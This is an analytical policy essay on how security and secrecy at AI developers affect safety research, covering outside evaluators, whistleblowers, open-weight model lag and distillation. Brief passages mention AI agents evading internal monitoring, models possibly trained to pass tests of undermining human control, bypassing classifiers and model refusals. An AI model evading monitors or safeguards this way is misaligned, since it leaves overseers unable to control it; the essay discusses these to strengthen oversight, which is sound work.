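If safety research often improves capability, the label "safety" is a poor guide to what should stay open. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how well safety and capability can be told apart. They combined the results of dozens of models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. Then they checked whether models with higher scores also did better on tests that researchers present as measures of safety.

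More capable models scored better on many of the tests. The correlation between capability and score was about 80% for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly, and similar for a popular test of ethical knowledge. But more capable models did not reliably do better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and they looked worse on WMDP, where knowing the answers counts as dangerous. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

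The study is a good reason for a rule about openness not to exempt work just because it raises a safety score. It doesn't show which papers to restrict, though. The correlation across models means that bigger and better-trained models tend to score higher, but a particular method could still make a model more truthful without making it more capable. To check, a reviewer would have to measure a model's general ability before and after applying the method. That is often feasible for a training method but much harder for an idea whose applications nobody has thought of yet.

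*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities to do harm. Working with a rival reveals more than publishing a paper does, because the rival's researchers also get a look at colleagues, computers and unpublished ideas. Two areas look suitable for cooperation: ways to verify claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for handling an incident.

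Verification is a sensible choice because neither government would trust a method that the other had designed alone. But a participant could try to leave a weakness in the shared design, or learn how to evade it. Protocols should be easier, because two companies can agree on whom to call about an escaped model without explaining how they trained it. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents.

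### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what it would take to protect ideas that a government or company has decided to keep secret. Their definition of algorithmic insights includes improvements to training, improvements made after the main training run, such as RLHF, and better ways of running a finished model. It excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

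Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but an idea may exist at once in a program, a design document, a chat message and several people's heads, and a thief needs only one of them. The experts consulted for the study said the main idea behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. An insight's value was not strongly linked to how easy it was to defend.

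The study lists 44 attack methods, including six it adds specifically for insights. A spy might read a screen over someone's shoulder, question a former employee or draw a researcher into friendly conversation about work. The experts worried more about human contacts like these than about any other kind of threat. They also mentioned accidental leaks at conferences, so encouraging safety researchers to attend them carries some risk.

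Stolen ideas are less useful than stolen weights in the short run. A thief can run a stolen model immediately, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a training method. But a well-equipped rival can use the method in every model it trains until something better replaces it. Protecting ideas therefore mostly defends against states and competing companies, and would do less to keep weapons from a small terrorist group. However, some techniques for adapting a finished model are cheap enough for a few people to use.

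Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels to accompany RAND's five levels for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. At the third, a company formally sorts its information by sensitivity, divides its network into segments and sets up a programme to detect insider threats. The main principle is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what they need for their work. At the fourth and fifth levels, people work in isolated, shielded rooms after government-standard vetting, and the company restricts researchers' travel and communication.

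The top levels are hard to reconcile with open safety research at the same company. A researcher trying to explain why a model lies may need to know how the company trained it, which could be among its most closely guarded secrets. The company would then need to monitor that researcher's talks and friendships. It could reduce the conflict by protecting only a few insights this strictly. The study's levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, so they are a rough guide to what secrecy would require, and the study takes no position on which insights deserve it.

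Even good secrecy may not last. The Corson panel thought leaks were inevitable and that others would make the same discoveries in time. It also observed that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. In AI, once a company sold a model that reasons at length before it answers, every competitor knew that the approach worked.

### A test for release

Three questions can settle many cases. What would an attacker gain beyond what they could already get? What would defenders gain? Would a partial release give defenders most of that benefit?

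The comparison with what attackers already have matters because nearly any safety research helps them a little. "Defenders" should include universities, small companies and foreign developers, who would have to do without the research if it stayed private. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues stress in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a developer can choose what to share, with whom and when. They also point out that nobody can take back a publication, while a developer that has kept something private can still publish it later. This is a reason for caution in doubtful cases, but delay can also do harm if other developers are running models with the flaw that the research would fix.

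Wasil and colleagues recommend that companies fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, and send difficult cases to a board of safety and security staff. Researchers could also deposit unpublished findings in a private, time-stamped archive, which would let them prove later that they were first and give them less reason to rush publication. However, a board inside the company may be biased towards judging embarrassing results to be dangerous.

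Here is how the test might work for five items.

| Item | Attacker's gain | Defenders' gain | Suggested release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Very small | Large | Everything |
| Bioweapon test questions | Possibly large | Large for a few testers | Method and results public; questions for vetted testers |
| Interpretability method | Usually small | Large | Method and code public; findings about closed models case by case |
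| Training-efficiency trick | Large for a rival developer | Small | Keep private for a time |
| Safety classifier's weights | Moderate | Large for small companies | General classifier public; the one guarding a frontier model private |

The evaluation framework is the easiest tool to keep open. Software that feeds questions to a model and records its answers is not hard to write, so a capable attacker gains only some convenience from it. The one sensitive part might be the program that helps the model plan, which testers often provide along with tools to find out what the model can do at its best. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such programs as algorithmic insights. A company that has built an unusually good one can release the framework with a plain version and lend the better one to evaluators.

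Whether bioweapon test questions can be published depends on how practical they are. Researchers can publish textbook questions, which add little to what a library already offers. Questions based on unwritten laboratory experience could give amateurs the knowledge they need to succeed. Few organisations need to run this kind of test, so a partial release serves nearly all of them. The public would still have to trust the testers, but publishing the method, some harmless sample questions and the experts' own scores would partly make up for that.

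An interpretability method should be released by default, even though the refusal study shows that such a method can help an attacker. Other researchers need to be able to find its mistakes, because a developer that relies on a faulty method might declare a dangerous model safe. A detailed map of a particular closed model is riskier to publish, because it might show an attacker which inputs would get past the model's safeguards and could reveal something about the architecture. The developer could publish the method with a demonstration on an open-weight model and give the map to outside evaluators.

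The training-efficiency trick is the clearest candidate for secrecy, though the benefit is easy to overstate. Suppose it cuts the computing power needed for a given result by 20%. Computing requirements have historically halved about every eight months, so a 20% cut equals roughly two and a half months of ordinary progress. If a rival is likely to find the same trick within weeks, keeping it secret achieves too little to justify strict security for everyone who knows it. The trick would also fail the Corson panel's fourth criterion if Chinese developers already had it. A company can reasonably keep such a trick to itself, but only a much larger benefit would justify a legal ban on university researchers publishing similar work.

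Whether to release the classifier is the hardest to decide. Someone with the weights can try millions of disguised requests on their own computer, where nobody will notice or close their account, and then use the ones that work on the real service. But without a public classifier, a small company that cannot build its own may have none. A developer can get most of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by releasing a general classifier and keeping private the one that protects its frontier model, provided the two differ enough. If it made both from the same data in the same way, a trick that fools one may well fool the other, and the developer should test for this before publishing.

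## What does secrecy cost safety research?

Security rules would limit safety research even if the law let every safety paper and testing tool circulate freely, because researchers study the guarded models themselves. Someone investigating why a model deceives its users needs to question it at length, examine its internal activity and try changing it. A secure company restricts these kinds of access.

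### How security rules reach safety work

Fewer people inside the company are allowed access to the model. RAND's benchmark allows only 50 places in the sealed room. If a company has 40 interpretability researchers and several hundred engineers preparing the next release, they will compete for those places, and the engineers' work brings in the money.

Outside researchers who test a closed model through its public service often can't tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it, and the company may replace the model before they finish. Many study open-weight models instead. The study that traced refusals to a single pattern, for example, covered only open-weight models, so its finding may not hold for closed frontier models.

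Papers by an AI developer's own staff have to wait for company review. Developers release new models every few months, so a paper that waits half a year may describe a model that few people still use. By then, competitors will have trained their next models without any fix it proposes.

Security can also become a cover for other motives. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are reasonable, but a reader can't tell which one applied to a redacted paragraph, or whether the motive was to avoid embarrassment.

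### What companies hold back

A 2025 forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, collects what current and former employees have said about unpublished safety work. Its author is confident that frontier developers keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and suspects that ordinary reasons explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a team under pressure will use a result before publishing it.

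Accounts from OpenAI differ on how much of its safety work is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it isn't. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the research relevant to existential risk is. They could both be right, because French-Owen was counting practical work on problems like hate speech and self-harm, which makes up most of the safety work. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that other people might feel more pressure.

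The post cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals, including on safety. The concern about how Gemini compares is unrelated to security. The post gives a more favorable account of Anthropic, where one researcher described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things", but its author spoke to only two people there.

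A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a paper about a problem if it didn't also offer a solution. This is more worrying than the embargo, because a filter like this holds back papers on problems a company can't solve, which are the ones where outside help would be most useful.

Other former employees have described similar pressure. Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, on a "chilling effect" and the growing influence of its communications and lobbying staff over what researchers could publish. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, when he left that October, complained of increasingly restrictive limits on published research. According to Windows Central, anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms.

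The post calls deliberate withholding for commercial gain "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to be ready first when regulation tightens. It might also withhold a method that it finds too expensive to use, since publishing the method would lead people to ask why it doesn't use it. The best evidence for hoarding comes from self-driving car companies, where people interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025 described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and not as something to share for the public good.

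For AI, the evidence is a handful of anecdotes. They could overstate the problem, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk, or understate it, because confidentiality agreements keep others quiet. The anecdotes support the claim that some research is withheld, and perhaps that this has become more common, but they can't show how much important research is missing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly to pass safety information between competitors. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The agreement's public terms don't appear to cover fixes, so a company could warn its rivals about a dangerous behaviour without telling them how it had fixed it.

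### Does secrecy weaken the people who practise it?

When researchers can't share their work, they lose outside readers who could have found its mistakes. If five colleagues review a flawed safety test and each has a 10% chance of spotting the flaw, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. With fifty outside readers, the chance is 78% even if each has only a 3% chance. Both figures assume that the reviewers don't share blind spots.

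The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued more broadly against secrecy in *The Weapon of Openness*, a 1989 Foresight Institute essay. He distinguished ordinary errors, which anyone can correct without embarrassing a powerful person, from "cherished" errors, which a powerful person has a reason to keep. Critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings when science is open, but in a secret project the argument stays inside the organisation, where political strength tends to decide it. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism, often from the only people who could have objected. Kantrowitz concluded that secretive countries would fall behind open ones in the long run, even in military technology.

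Kantrowitz accepts that secrecy can work for a while. He attributes the Manhattan Project's success to the war and to its scientists, who came from open universities and brought their habits with them. In his view, organisations that stay secret for decades would lose those habits.

Sceptics reply that long-lived secret organisations don't show this decline. The US National Security Agency and the large defence contractors weren't obviously worse at secret work in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. This comparison isn't decisive either, since budgets grew over the same period and nobody knows how a more open NSA would have performed. But Kantrowitz predicted a worsening trend and offered few examples of one, so the essay's defenders need to show that it exists. If the harm from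 secrecy is steady rather than growing, a government could reasonably accept it for as long as the secrets were worth keeping.

Private companies are another awkward case for Kantrowitz, because most of them develop products in secret and many do it well, but their customers soon discover whether a product works. Flaws in a method for catching deceptive models take much longer to discover, because a model that evades the method looks the same as an honest one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent. The field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers may have unintentionally trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Such a field probably contains many errors, including some that researchers are reluctant to give up. Kantrowitz's point about correcting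 errors therefore seems to hold for AI safety even if the prediction of long-term decay is wrong.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

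OpenAI said "a thorough investigation found" that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to Hugging Face (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not said publicly what each person did.

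The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. Each of them gives a different account of what went wrong:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job.
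- Wang says the reason given was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was coordinating work between companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

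The two sides disagree most about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing policies for the investigation as it went along. Both could be true, since a general ban on sharing secrets can be clear even if nobody has explained how it applies to an investigator the company invited in.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has released no documents, and the letter comes from people defending their reputations. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, "the way" he communicated could mean that he used the wrong channel or that he told METR something OpenAI wanted hidden. Wang's explanation doesn't involve METR, so the three dismissals may not have a common cause.

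The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. It hasn't, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Their fear that the firings would discourage remaining staff from working with outside evaluators is harder to dismiss. People who do this work constantly handle sensitive information, so they have more chances to break a rule than most of their colleagues, and a company that wanted to remove one of them could probably find a breach. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Doing so would take very little effort, and it would strengthen OpenAI's case if an employee really did break the rules.

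### Who can redact, delay or refuse?

Most remedies give some outsiders more access without giving everyone full access. Structured access can give researchers more than customers get, such as a version of the model without refusals. Outsiders who need to look inside the model could work in a sealed room or send in a program for the developer's staff to run. In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses the researchers, approves each experiment and checks the results before releasing them. This protects the weights well, but the developer may never admit a known critic.

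Embedded evaluators have a stronger position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own employees', with company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. Boero (2026) presents this as central to the arrangement in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

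METR had already been working at Anthropic since August on a separate question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and used about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, staffing and benchmarks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

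METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. That is a security reason for anyone worried about rivals catching up, and also a commercial one. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

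The study also exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its evaluators. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left readers thinking that the company was further from a factor of 2 than it was.

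This mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when a model needs closer attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's June framework, public information should lead an outsider to roughly the same view as someone who had seen everything. The August report seems to have fallen short of that standard, and outsiders know this only because METR had access.

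Gyges (2026) takes a harsher view in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority seems the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The criticism is a weaker argument against having embedded evaluators at all, since the August discrepancy came to light even though METR had no power to compel Anthropic.

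OpenAI announced its own version in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI can also quietly refuse scrutiny of a system by leaving it out of the agreed scope, since assessors then can't report on it.

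A recent test at OpenAI shows what outside researchers can achieve with access. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap that no outsider could have found through the public service. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

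| Arrangement | Who can redact | Who can delay | Who can refuse or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access or sealed room | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic; METR may disclose that it did | Anthropic's review takes time, but METR published its study a week after finishing work on site | Anthropic can't veto a report but could end the arrangement |
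| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may request it | OpenAI, through the agreed scope or by ending the agreement |
| Employee reporting to a government | Nobody at the company | Nobody at the company | The law forbids retaliation for covered reports |
| Independent testing of a public model | Nobody | Nobody | The developer can close the account |

### Protecting whistleblowers and testers

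Employees sometimes have to raise concerns outside their company. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covers a 2024 open letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees, and two from Google DeepMind, wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. The letter gave few details, which could be because the agreements prevented it or because the signatories had little to reveal.

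California's SB 53 now protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators like METR as recipients, so it would give little help to a researcher accused of telling METR too much.

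Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list. A spy could exploit a general right to share secrets with outsiders more easily than a right to share them only with a few vetted people who already have access to the building.

People who test public models face a different problem, because a safety test can look like misuse. To check whether a model will help with a bioweapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and the company may close the account or sue. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone testing a model for deception rather than security flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who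 test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. OpenAI's bug-hunting programme gave similar protection to the three people who broke into its systems in September, but the company decides what such a programme covers.

### Can outsiders work inside a secure facility?

Every outsider who holds a company's secrets is another target. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. According to a separate account by METR (2026), the organization sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, and its researchers refer to unreleased models by codename. These precautions are sensible for a small non-profit but wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service.

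Bringing evaluators into the developer's building is safer than sending them the material, because they use the company's machines under its monitoring and leave with a report. Strong security and outside scrutiny are fairly compatible here, since an evaluator mostly needs to run tests, read documents and question staff, none of which requires a copy of the weights.

Interpretability research is harder to reconcile with secrecy because it studies the model's internals. The draft SL5 standard keeps readable weights inside Weight Enclaves, where every program needs approval before it runs.

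The limit on outgoing data hinders research less when the analysis runs inside the enclave and only the results leave. If a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a conversation of 1,000 tokens generates 2 GB of internal activity. Under a limit of 50 GB a year, researchers could export the activity from 25 conversations. If they analyzed it inside the enclave and exported only 1 MB diagrams, they could export 50,000 diagrams a year.

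Delay is a bigger problem. Interpretability researchers often work by trying something, looking at the result and trying a variation. Someone who might test 20 variations in an afternoon would need four working weeks if each one took a day to approve. The company could approve a set of basic operations in advance, such as reading one layer or erasing one pattern, and let researchers combine them freely. That would restore much of the speed, but it would also make composition attacks possible, so the company would have to restrict some sequences or check the results more carefully.

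Researchers can also develop a method on a smaller model outside the enclave and take it inside only for the final test. This probably works for most methods, but less well for studying behaviour that appears only in the largest models, which may be the behaviour that matters most.

For university researchers, the paperwork could be a bigger obstacle than the technology. They might have to go through the draft's staff vetting, and the rules for foreign nationals are still unsettled. Escorted visits would avoid some of this vetting. The university could also lose its exemption from export controls if a contract made publication depend on the company's approval.

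So interpretability research at SL5 looks possible but slow, and open mainly to employees and a few vetted outsiders. Anthropic could measure how slow by including an interpretability team in its tests of high-security environments and publishing that team's results separately. Doing this before the designs are final would be better, because a route for outside researchers will be much harder to add once the enclave is built and certified.

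## Do open-weight models and distillation defeat the controls?

Even perfect security for a model is useful only until someone else offers a similar one. Open-weight models keep improving, and a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers without access to the weights. Critics therefore ask whether guarded buildings and slower research would achieve more than a short delay.

### How long until the abilities are free?

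Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a scale built for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

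Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Such a lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, so measuring it on release day understates the usual lag.

The lag also depends on what the tests measure. The research group Epoch AI uses a general index of ability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those with private questions. This may be because open-weight developers train harder for the well-known public tests, in which case the public scores overstate their models' ability.

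Two studies measured how well open-weight models carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examined GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

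| What was measured | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 (best American model: 6) |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Length of task completed | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |
| Cyberattack tests, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 |
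| Cyberattack index | Barry | 6 to 7 |

For cyberattacks, one of the abilities that most worry governments, six months seems a better estimate than three. All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a spy who stole an unreleased model could gain a longer lead.

### What can defenders do in a few months?

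If a developer guards one model perfectly and open-weight models match it four months after its release, the security delays criminals' access to that level of capability by about four months, compared with a theft on release day. If the developer also guards each new model, criminals stay about four months behind for as long as the lag lasts.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. In a hypothetical case, a new model finds 1,000 flaws in a hospital group's software, and the group's engineers can fix 200 a month. They would have fixed about 400 if an open-weight model caught up after 64 days, but all 1,000 if it took six months. So the choice between the table's measures of the lag matters a good deal.

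Defenders also have to deliver their fixes quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The half-year delay helps defenders less in biology, because a government can't build a vaccine stockpile in that time.

Once an ability reaches open-weight models, their built-in refusals offer little protection. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again. In another evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

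A short lag also lowers the cost of security. If open-weight models catch up in four months and a company releases a new flagship every three months, only its newest one or two public models and any unreleased ones need the strictest protection.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

To distil a model, a developer writes a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, and sends them to a stronger model. The developer keeps the good answers and trains its own model to predict them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that the original technical form of distillation isn't possible through public services, because they don't return the information it needs. Developers are doing something closer to buying training data written by a better model.

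CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other uses of the stronger model. A developer can use it to remove errors from training data or trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success.

Vaults, egress limits and confidential computing don't prevent distillation, because customers are supposed to receive the model's answers. According to CNAS, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would send out 400 billion in under ten hours. At an assumed $15 per million tokens,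 the exchanges would cost between $2 million and $6 million.

Lawfare reports that the exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A legitimate customer could easily generate that many. A developer can prevent distillation completely only by keeping the model off the market, as the SL5 draft's isolated network would.

### The September 2026 warning

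The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

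The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which forward requests and disguise their origin. Teams of developers share premium subscriptions to save money, and when a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. MiniMax allegedly tried to make Anthropic's coding tool respond as if the tool were a MiniMax product.

The advisory lists which models each company copied and for what skills, but the agencies published no account records or samples. Some details are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the advisory's dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight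 model that anyone can download.

These problems don't undermine the basic accusation, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported campaigns by named Chinese companies and Google had described similar activity. But they are a reason to be cautious about the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common, neutral technique, said American companies distil Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance,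 and that four of the companies did not immediately respond to ABC.

The ministry is right that the copying goes both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, an American company that used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, whereas the agencies accuse Chinese companies of disguising their identity to break a provider's terms. Neither ministry addresses that part of the charge in its published answer.

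### Would Chinese models fall behind without it?

CNAS argues that capable companies in a fierce market would not put this much effort into something that didn't work. It also compares the tokens taken from Claude with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for one stage of training R1. If three companies split the Claude tokens equally, each would have roughly 8 to 21 times as many as DeepSeek used, which is a lot of data but well short of the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims.

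A developer's blog post, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a head start before reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains in ability. If so, chips matter more than stolen answers, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power. CNAS would reply that American models can help at that stage too, by grading the attempts of the model being trained.

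The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which appeared in June 2026. That data may have helped, but by a rough comparison it didn't make K3 as capable as Fable 5. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. If Moonshot released the weights at the end of July, as it had announced, K3 was level with the best closed models of late April, before Fable 5 appeared.

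Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly wrote in an April memo that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is slightly at odds with the agencies' later warning, although a copy can save its maker time and money without being as good as the original.

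Nobody outside the companies can properly measure the effect of distillation. CNAS explains that measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The effect probably also varies by company. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack data, and that China's technology giants would lose much less if they had to stop. A successful crackdown would therefore probably lengthen the open-weight lag, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

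### Can companies stop the copying?

The three agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, quietly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with one another.

A distillation campaign spread over thousands of modest accounts is much harder to notice than a single account that uses its maximum allowance from the first day. Each company also sees only the part of the campaign that passes through its own systems. For example, Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with Anthropic. CNAS adds that privacy duties and other legal limits make it hard for rival developers to exchange live data.

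Altered answers could make stolen data less useful, but the agencies report that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect them. Altering answers could also damage safety research. An outside tester who sends thousands of similar prompts, as automated safety tests do, may look just like someone copying the model. If the developer secretly gives that tester worse answers, the tester will publish findings about a model that ordinary customers never use. Developers could avoid this by registering testers and promising them unaltered answers, though anonymous testers could still receive altered ones.

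A bill that a House committee unanimously approved in April 2026 would direct the government to identify and punish companies that distil American models without permission. Lambert warns in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* against treating distillation itself as an attack, because universities and businesses depend on it. A ban on using fake accounts and disguised locations would still let them use it.

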